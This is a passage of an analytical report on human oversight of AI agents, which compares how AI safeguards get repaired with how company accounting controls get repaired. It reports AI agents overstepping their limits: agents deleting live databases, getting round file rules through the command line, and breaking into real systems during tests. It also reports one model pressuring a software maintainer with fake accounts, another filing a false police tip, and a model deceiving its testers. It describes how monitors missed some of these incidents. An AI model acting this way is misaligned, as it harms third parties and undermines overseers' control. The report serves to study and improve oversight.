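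The British declaration covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones, so a board could decide that the limits on an AI agent are a material control even if the agent has nothing to do with the accounts. But the Code leaves that decision to the board and doesn't require an auditor to check it. American experience suggests that the first declarations will reveal previously unreported weaknesses. It gives less reason to expect boards to repair them all, although large British companies should do better than the tiny American ones that file most adverse reports.

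### Which requirements led to repairs

The strongest evidence of a measure leading to repairs is for independent testing, though company growth may explain much of the apparent effect. Requiring managers to carry out and publish an assessment did about as much as an audit to expose weaknesses, but publication was much less effective at getting small companies to act. Penalties as small and rare as those of 2019 can't have influenced many decisions. Larger or more likely penalties might still work, but the SEC has hardly tried them on companies that disclose a weakness and leave it unfixed.

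The effect of deadlines is the hardest to isolate. A company about to lose its exemption knows when its controls must be ready, but it also knows that an auditor will test them, so its repairs could be a response to either. Federal directive 22-01 likewise combines a deadline with a warning that attackers are using the flaw. The four companies of 2019 had to report on their controls every year, which was in effect an annual deadline, and they missed it at least seven times. The deadline had little effect on them when missing it only meant adding another paragraph to the annual report.

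## Whether organisations are keeping oversight of their AI agents

Few companies have to report publicly on how they supervise their AI agents, so the evidence comes from users' complaints, interviews, suppliers' usage data and surveys. Much of it suggests that people check fewer individual actions as they get used to agents. It is less clear whether other kinds of oversight make up for this.

### Reports of agents damaging files

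*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without asking permission. Most of the reports came from GitHub, where users post bugs. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a flaw that had not yet caused demonstrated harm.

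Human review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a few of which were also among the 80, the approval prompt didn't give users enough information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will do.

Faults in the software around the model were more common, contributing to 218 reports. In 77 of them, the agent got round a rule by using the command line. A rule might stop the agent's built-in tool from opening a file but not stop an ordinary system command from opening it. Such a rule has a gap from the start, rather than weakening over time.

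Some users also removed limits that got in their way. Many products offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to switch the sandbox off altogether. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

These reports can't show how often agents cause damage, or whether automatic approval makes damage more likely, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. Automatic approval was a contributing factor in 28 per cent of the 80 reports. Sessions with automatic approval would be about 3.4 times as risky as the rest if users switch it on in 10 per cent of sessions, but about 0.6 times as risky if they switch it on in 40 per cent. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the checks off, which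 would make those sessions about 1.1 times as risky as the rest, but that figure covers only one product.

Complaints are also a biased sample. A user who denies an agent's request to delete a folder has nothing to complain about, so the sample leaves out the approval prompts that worked.

### How practitioners decide what to approve

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how people handle approval prompts in ordinary work. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Thirteen of the interviewees worked at companies with more than 500 staff, and 14 used AI assistants every day.

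Several interviewees described production pressure. One said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would test the result and ship it if it worked. "I'm not going to read anything", they said. Another said they often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

Others were tired or had stopped paying attention to the requests. An interviewee who did read each request called it exhausting. Another had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. In the survey, 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 21 per cent approved requests by default. Agents also display an account of their reasoning, but 42 per cent sometimes skipped it or read less of it because they were tired, short of time or overloaded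 with information.

People are more careful, however, when an agent's request is riskier. In the survey, 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56 per cent would never give an agent full administrator rights. This fits the cost view, since they save their attention for the mistakes that would do the most harm.

But people's accounts of their own vigilance are weak evidence. Of the 107 respondents, 75 said they paid close attention to permissions and only 51 said they read requests carefully, so at least 24 said they paid close attention but did not say they read requests carefully. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the clearly dangerous ones.

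The respondents were also volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and the study relied on their memories rather than records of what they approved. The study supports the drift view's account of how oversight weakens, but it can't show how much worse people get at catching errors.

Approval rates don't show whether organisations are keeping oversight of their agents either. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the share at 97 per cent. If both figures cover the same kinds of prompt, refusals fell from seven in every 100 to three, but that could be because the agents improved or because users became careless.

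Salerno and colleagues warn that a system that learns a user's preferences from past approvals could turn a bad habit into a standing rule, because a person who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or late. Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

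### Whether oversight is changing form or thinning

Anthropic's study of its own users, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), provides the best evidence that oversight is changing form. According to jc-aiwiki, a set of online notes on the study, new users approved everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time, while people who had used Claude Code for at least 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

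On this reading, experienced users have replaced a preventive control with a detective one. Instead of approving each step, they watch the work and intervene when it goes wrong. Salerno's survey, which let respondents choose more than one method, found a similar mix.

| How respondents supervise agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent as it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
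| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |

Detective controls work only if somebody notices the problem in time to fix it. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 83 per cent of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm immediately, but full recovery was impossible in 40 per cent of the cases with a known outcome. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

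Software can make late checking safer. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. In eight of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. But the file system can't undo a leak, so it still has to ask the user before an agent opens something secret.

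One argument that oversight is thinning is that agents now do much more between checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest 0.1 per cent of Claude Code runs went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The median run stayed at about 45 seconds, so most users were not leaving agents alone for long.

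second-brain-nuxt's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* summarises an internal study based on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. Between February and August 2025, the number of actions Claude Code took in a row without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Engineers also reported losing the deep expertise they would need to supervise the agent. Most staff still said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

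By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to The State of AI. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and 130 of its research staff gave a median estimate of about four times the output. But the volume of code matters more for oversight than its value, because someone has to check all of it. If engineers spent twice as long on review as before, each line would still get only a quarter of the attention, unless software did some of the checking.

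People outside the company are also trusting agents with more valuable work. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25 per cent.

The usage data fit both accounts. More interruptions could mean that experienced users watch more closely, or that agents with more freedom do more things that need stopping. People who reach 750 sessions are unlikely to be typical, and may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Claude Code required manual approval by default when Anthropic collected these data, so people had to opt in to automatic approval. Now that automatic review is the default for most users, a similar comparison would show less about what users prefer.

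Oversight should be judged by the share of harmful actions that people or safeguards stop. That share should hold steady as people answer fewer prompts if oversight is only changing form, and fall if oversight is weakening. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people caught so few of the dangerous ones that dropping prompts may lose little protection. The test didn't measure how much people catch when they interrupt an agent or review its finished work, so it doesn't show whether those methods are an adequate replacement.

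### What the 2026 surveys measured

Three surveys of organisations and their staff seem to conflict. JumpCloud, which sells software for controlling what employees and AI agents can access, announced in *New Study* (2026) that human oversight was falling fast. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that companies were becoming more cautious, based on a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of its readers and panel members. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, concluded in *Agents on a leash* (2026) that human review was still the norm.

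| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpCloud, published July 2026 | IT leaders | Organisations that require human review before high-risk actions | Fell from 40% to 25% |
| JumpCloud, published July 2026 | IT leaders | Organisations that allow full autonomy without human review | Rose from 11% to 26% |
| VentureBeat, July and August 2026 | 108 respondents, then 140 | Organisations with autonomous agents that let some changes go live on automated tests alone, or are building towards this within a year | Fell from 75% to 56% |
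| Stack Overflow, April 2026 | 1,100 developers and other professionals | People who rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot | 63% |

JumpCloud and Stack Overflow describe these results without quoting the questions, so the table uses their descriptions. JumpCloud's announcement also gives no sample size. For JumpCloud's previous survey, described in its *Q1 2026 IT Trends* (2026), the research firm Redpoint questioned 825 IT leaders at American and British organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees in September 2025. If the 40 per cent comes from that survey, the fall may have taken about nine months rather than the six JumpCloud reports.

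Krishna (2026), writing for JumpCloud, explains in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* that the company uses "high-risk" to mean actions taken directly inside critical databases, live systems and communication platforms. Krishna adds that the most common form of oversight is now automated review after the action, which 44 per cent of organisations use. Human review fell by 15 points and full autonomy rose by 15. If each organisation could give only one answer, the share doing anything else was 49 per cent both times, so the net shift was from human review to no review. Some organisations may still have moved to automated review while others abandoned it.

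The fall in human review also doesn't prove that any organisation dropped a control. Suppose that 100 organisations use agents and 40 of them require human review. If another 60 start using agents and none requires it, the share falls from 40 to 25 per cent, although the original 40 have all kept their rule. The example is extreme, but agents have spread quickly, and newcomers probably account for part of the fall. To separate the effect of newcomers from that of organisations dropping review, JumpCloud would have to survey the same organisations again.

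VentureBeat's figure combines what companies do with what they plan. In August, only 32 per cent of organisations with autonomous agents already let some low-risk changes go live without human review, and another 24 per cent were working towards doing so. Plans can change in a month much more easily than working systems can. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

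The drop is probably too large to be chance alone. If about 90 of July's respondents had autonomous agents, the 95 per cent interval for the 19-point fall would run from about 6 to 32 points. But this calculation assumes random samples, and VentureBeat's respondents selected themselves. More of them made final purchasing decisions in August than in July. That doesn't explain the fall, since the share dropped from 88 to 61 per cent among those decision-makers, but August's respondents may have differed from July's in other ways. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), an earlier survey of 157 companies, put the share at two thirds. If all three surveys used the same base, the share rose by about eight points and then fell by 19, all within about two months. That looks more like a change in who answered than in how companies work.

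Stack Overflow's finding that 63 per cent of respondents rarely or never let an agent run alone describes individuals, although Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, presents the results as showing how businesses deploy agents. A developer may choose never to let an agent run alone even if their company allows it. The 63 per cent may also include people who don't use agents, who made up 41 per cent of the sample. If it does, and all of them answered "never", only 22 of every 59 users (37 per cent) rarely or never let an agent run alone. Stack Overflow also found that 60 per cent of respondents block agents from making unapproved system changes.

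The surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. JumpCloud found that 26 per cent of organisations allow full autonomy, and VentureBeat found that 32 per cent of those with autonomous agents let some low-risk changes through. Both figures are compatible with most developers supervising their agents. The surveys disagree about how oversight is changing, and JumpCloud's result deserves somewhat more weight on that question because it describes what organisations require now, not what they plan. But JumpCloud sells a remedy for the problem it reports. Its survey also ended before VentureBeat's began in August, so companies could have relaxed their controls in the first half of the year and then become more cautious.

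*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and found that 68 per cent of agents in live use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Researchers could use this figure as a baseline and ask similar respondents the same question again. They would learn more about oversight this way than by asking companies how much they trust their agents, because a limit on steps is part of how the agent works.

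### What happens after an incident

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS and all its backups in nine seconds. It was one of 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute logged that year, according to Mills (2026) in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*.

The agent could reach the backups as well as the live data, so the backups could have protected the company from a broken disk but not from its own agent. Nothing delayed the deletion long enough for a person to cancel it. It took nine seconds, and even someone watching the screen would struggle to read, understand and stop a command in that time. Keeping deleted data for two days before erasing it would have given the company time to recover it, and would rarely have slowed anyone's work.

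Specialists knew about weaknesses of this kind. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, sets out ten principles for managing agents. The first is "least privilege", which means giving an account only the access it needs. The contributors conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless companies have stronger incentives to use them. This supports the outside-check view, though it is the contributors' judgement rather than a measurement.

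Mills also cites IBM's finding that 92 per cent of AI-related breaches involved organisations without basic access controls. Like the reports of damaged files, this figure needs a comparison. JumpCloud found that only 21 per cent of organisations had controls for accounts that belong to software, so most organisations without a breach may lack them too. If both companies meant the same controls, organisations without them would be about three times as likely to have a breach as those with them. Their definitions probably differ somewhat, so the true ratio could be much larger or smaller.

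marq-ai-wiki's *Your AI agent fails 97.5 percent of real work* describes another deletion. A developer named Alexey had an agent that ran a command meant to clear out temporary duplicates, but it destroyed his live database, network and servers. Recovering the data took 24 hours, an emergency upgrade to his Amazon support plan and some luck. He immediately took away the agent's right to run commands, and he now reviews every infrastructure change himself. Software will enforce the ban on running commands until he reverses it, but he will have to find time for the reviews alongside his other work.

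thenote.app's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that in VentureBeat's July survey, the companies most likely to be removing people from decisions were those whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed customers. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of these companies were doing so. Just under half of the companies surveyed had experienced such a failure, so if 75 per cent of all the companies were removing people from decisions, about 65 per cent of those without such a failure were doing so.

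The failures may not have caused this difference, because a company that uses many agents will have both more failures and more reason to automate its checks. But trust in automated tests grew mainly among companies that had not had a failure, so those that had were removing human review without much new confidence in the tests replacing it. They may have done this because of production pressure, or because they judged that the failures had cost less than the reviews.

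Some companies may have no routine for learning from failures. Mills reports a study by BSI Group, a British standards body, which found that three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year and fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents. So at least a quarter had a failure and no such process.

Incidents can also influence people who weren't involved. One of Salerno's interviewees had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. This effect may help explain VentureBeat's August result, but the survey didn't establish a cause. It also didn't follow the same companies over time, so it can't show how long greater caution lasts. NASA added safety staff after Challenger and later cut them, which is a reason to check again after a year or two.

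### The missing repair rate

Nobody has yet published a repair rate for weaknesses in agent safeguards, as Goh did for company accounts. The 83 reports that Zhong and colleagues classified as weaknesses would make a good starting list. Researchers could test each weakness in the current version of the product and repeat the test a year later. If half were fixed, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, which is precise enough for a first estimate.

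They would have to run the tests themselves, because a developer can close a bug report without fixing the fault, just as AirTran declared its accounting weaknesses repaired before it had to correct its accounts. They would also need to check the companies that use the product, because after a supplier closes the command-line loophole in its newest version, a customer might still run an older version or keep a rule that approves the dangerous command.

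Even then, the list would miss weaknesses that exist only inside a company, such as a team that approves every request without reading it. Finding those would take an inspector with access to the company's logs, or a manager willing to plant a dangerous request and count how many people approve it.

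## How AI developers handle known weaknesses in their own safeguards

Some AI developers log what their agents do and have begun to search the logs for failures. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed cases of models doing things nobody had authorised, mostly during tests. The dates in their accounts show how long some of the weaknesses lasted before anyone noticed and how quickly each organisation responded.

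| Case | Found | Made public | Main remedy | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three hacking tests that reached real systems | July | 30 July | Software that blocks such actions as they happen | METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed to investigate |
| Anthropic: a fourth such test, from January | August | 9 September | The same | The same |
| Anthropic: actions on real websites, including a false police tip on 18 July | 28 September (the tip) | 9 October | No live internet access in internal evaluations | Philadelphia police criticised the delay |
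| AISI: test agents that targeted real people | 28 July | 4 August | Real-time monitoring and tighter network controls | Anthropic analysed its model's behaviour |
| OpenAI: test agents that entered the systems of Hugging Face | July | 21 July | Two-week pause in some training, then stricter isolation | A lawsuit |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra failed alignment tests | By September | 28 September | OpenAI withheld the model | None known |

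The outsiders in the table examined what had gone wrong, but none appears to have published a test of whether the new controls work.

### Tests that reached the real internet

Developers test a model's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. In exercises that one outside partner built for Anthropic, models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Models then broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July.

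That search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, about seven months old. Preparing for an outside review had exposed a gap in Anthropic's own review before METR published anything. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents as serious.

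In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were biased towards believing this despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. It admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. The new diagnosis affects what needs fixing, because disconnecting the network corrects a configuration error but does not make a model less reckless.

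Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes the main repair. New software monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting online, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests for similar faults and found several configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. In accounting terms, these errors would be deficiencies short of a material weakness, and a company does not have to publish such deficiencies.

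Anthropic tested its monitors on the original incidents. The new blocking software caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But another new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident because it wrongly classified the target as simulated based on that reasoning. This failure supports the design of auto mode, whose classifier isn't given the agent's explanations.

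Retraining has helped less. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic credits changes in training with some of the improvement, but could not find a single root cause. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on a real network.

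### The UK government's own test

AISI deliberately gave its test agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident in about an hour. Agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 carried out nine of those ten runs, out of its total of 43. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

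AISI accepted part of the blame. Cyber Daily reports that the exercise had no apparent solution, which AISI thought had pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Both are deficiencies in design rather than operation.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, which called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI reviewed about 40,000 old transcripts for signs of similar behaviour and said it would add real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future tests. AISI's hacking tests no longer include internet access by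 default. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

On 23 October both organisations published studies of the model's behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's technical report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. Asking an agent whether its next action is harmful is therefore a weak safeguard, much as asking staff whether a control works is the weakest of an auditor's four tests.

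XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations found that newer models behaved better but disagreed about why. One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models more often detect that they are being tested. If the second is right, the retest may not show how the models behave in ordinary use. Neither study can rule this out, because both relied on simulations. A more convincing test would use records of the newer models' ordinary work, where nothing suggests a test.

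Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these incidents had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the tests in any of them. AISI did have some monitoring, since its security team noticed the data leaving, but it was not designed to watch the agents. This shared gap also explains why the remedies are so similar. Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI had each relied on a preventive control, such as an isolated network or a well-behaved model, and each added a detective control after the preventive one failed.

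### The false police tip

On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, used a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders to falsely claim that it had seen someone near the scene. It had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police system marked the message as spam and never passed it to detectives.

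Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called this "two-month delay" unacceptable. Almost 90 per cent of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so reading the logs sooner would have shortened the delay much more than a faster notification procedure.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The police department's spam filter stopped the tip, but it served as a compensating control only by chance, since Anthropic had no say over it. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent time on it before anyone at Anthropic knew it was false.

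The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified them and judged the real-world impact minimal. It published these cases even though it considered them much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

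Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). A ban like this takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But a company that sells agents for online work needs to know how they behave online, and tests on copied websites may miss problems that occur only on real ones. Staff will therefore have good reasons to ask for exceptions.

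According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), the ban is due to last until Anthropic is confident that it can control its agents. As in a management assessment, the company judges its own controls. Anthropic could instead set a condition an auditor would want, such as three months in which its monitors catch every forbidden action that an outside tester plants.

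### A model that OpenAI did not release

During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused certain training for two weeks while it tightened network controls, expanded monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August after putting new safety requirements in place. OpenAI says its new controls include an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it internally.

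Not all of OpenAI's rivals were slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted a few days before OpenAI's announcement that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public, which made delay more expensive.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, however, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for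 safety.

OpenAI kept the control in place even though it was releasing models weeks apart and the control directly obstructed a product. This is evidence against any claim that production pressure always overrides controls.

The case fits the cost view at least as well, though. An agent that ignores instructions is a poor product, especially for customers who want it to work unsupervised. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the control cost it perhaps a month or two of sales of a better model. Another incident soon after Hugging Face could have cost much more. The result is also consistent with Vaughan's account of NASA. She found that managers did stop flights when the danger was unmistakable, as it is when a model deceives its own testers. A harder test would be how a developer treats a model that narrowly fails testing when a competitor is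 ahead and the last incident was a year ago.

### How these repairs compare with the older record

All three organisations announced remedies within weeks of learning about a problem. Small companies often take years to remedy weak accounting controls, though changing an accounts department takes much longer than changing a network rule. Those companies usually know about the weakness all along, whereas the AI developers were slow to discover theirs. One incident went unnoticed for about seven months and another for 72 days.

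The comparison is biased in the developers' favour in two ways. First, it covers only weaknesses that they chose to publish or that outsiders had already noticed, so it would miss a fault that staff know about and tolerate. Second, the repairs are new. Failed repairs of accounting controls often took years to come to light, so a clean record of a few months is weak evidence that these repairs worked. However, each developer combined several kinds of remedy (isolation, monitoring and training), and in company accounts, combined remedies failed less often than single ones.

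### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. METR reviewed the August report and concluded in November that the report had understated how quickly Anthropic's AI research was speeding up. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research accelerated by AI, which the company could pass without recognising it if it underestimates the acceleration.

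METR published its own estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic could have been about to reach the same conclusion anyway.

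METR did what auditors do when they find a weakness that managers have left out of their own assessment. Its finding didn't depend on anyone at Anthropic admitting a mistake, which is where disclosure of financial weaknesses often fails. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help others accelerate their own research, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Investors don't see an auditor's working papers either, but the PCAOB can inspect them, and no public body has a similar duty to inspect METR's.

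*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A separate agreement covers the four hacking incidents. It lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information, but it lasts only eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR needed.

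In mid-November, OpenAI announced four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
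| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

METR's access at Anthropic looks broader, which matters because an assessor with a fixed scope can't easily follow an unexpected problem. Anthropic didn't know about its fourth incident when it first asked for an investigation of the other three. OpenAI benefits from using four organisations with different methods, because one may notice what another misses. It also depends less on the judgement of a single evaluator, whereas a blind spot at METR would affect both companies.

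The redaction terms will be hard to compare until there are more reports. The November assessment showed that even a narrow redaction can remove the most important page, and a broad power to redact does little harm if the company seldom uses it. Assessors could help by stating in each report how many passages the company removed and whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusions.

### What the law requires

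The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Developers must also make supervisors aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which is close to Bainbridge's concern. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

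These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A coding agent is usually not high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 does not cover most of the approval prompts discussed earlier.

Since August 2025, separate EU rules have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

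California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

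| Law | Disclosure | Independent testing | Deadline for repair | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to regulators, normally within 15 days | Developers assess most systems themselves | Immediate correction; regulators can set a limit of at most 15 working days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Not required by the Act, though a voluntary code calls for it in many cases | No fixed deadline | The same |
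| California's SB 53 | Public frameworks and model reports; critical incidents, to the state, within 15 days | Not required, but developers must describe any they used | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Public frameworks; incidents, to the state, within 72 hours | Not required | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's high-risk rules are the only ones here that set anything like a deadline for repairing a weakness. Neither state law has one, so a developer could report the same weakness every year, as the four companies that settled with the SEC in 2019 did. SB 53 does, however, make it illegal for a company to break its own published framework. If OpenAI's framework required it to withhold a model that failed a particular test, the company could face a penalty for releasing that model in California. But the company writes the framework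 and may revise it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

The false police tip shows how limited the reporting duties are. SB 53 defines a critical incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the tip would almost certainly not have qualified. Even if it had, Anthropic would have met the 15-day limit by telling the state when it told the police, because the clock starts when a developer discovers an incident. The nine-day delay after discovery would have exceeded New York's 72-hour limit, but that limit would not have covered the 72 days before discovery. A developer that seldom reads its logs therefore faces no deadline for an incident it hasn't noticed. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to review logs within a set time, which would make operating a detective control a legal duty.

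The state penalties are also small for companies this size. For a developer just above California's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and that share shrinks as the company grows, whereas the EU's 3 per cent fine rises with revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, a single $1 million penalty would not justify a safeguard that costs $5 million a year, even if discovery were certain. A possible EU fine of $300 million would justify it at a 2 per cent chance of discovery. Lawsuits and lost customers may matter more to developers than either penalty, and SB 53 could make lawsuits easier by putting companies' safety commitments in writing.

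Congress has passed no comparable federal law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Developers that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would provide independent testing and a serious penalty, but a test before release wouldn't detect a safeguard loosened afterwards.

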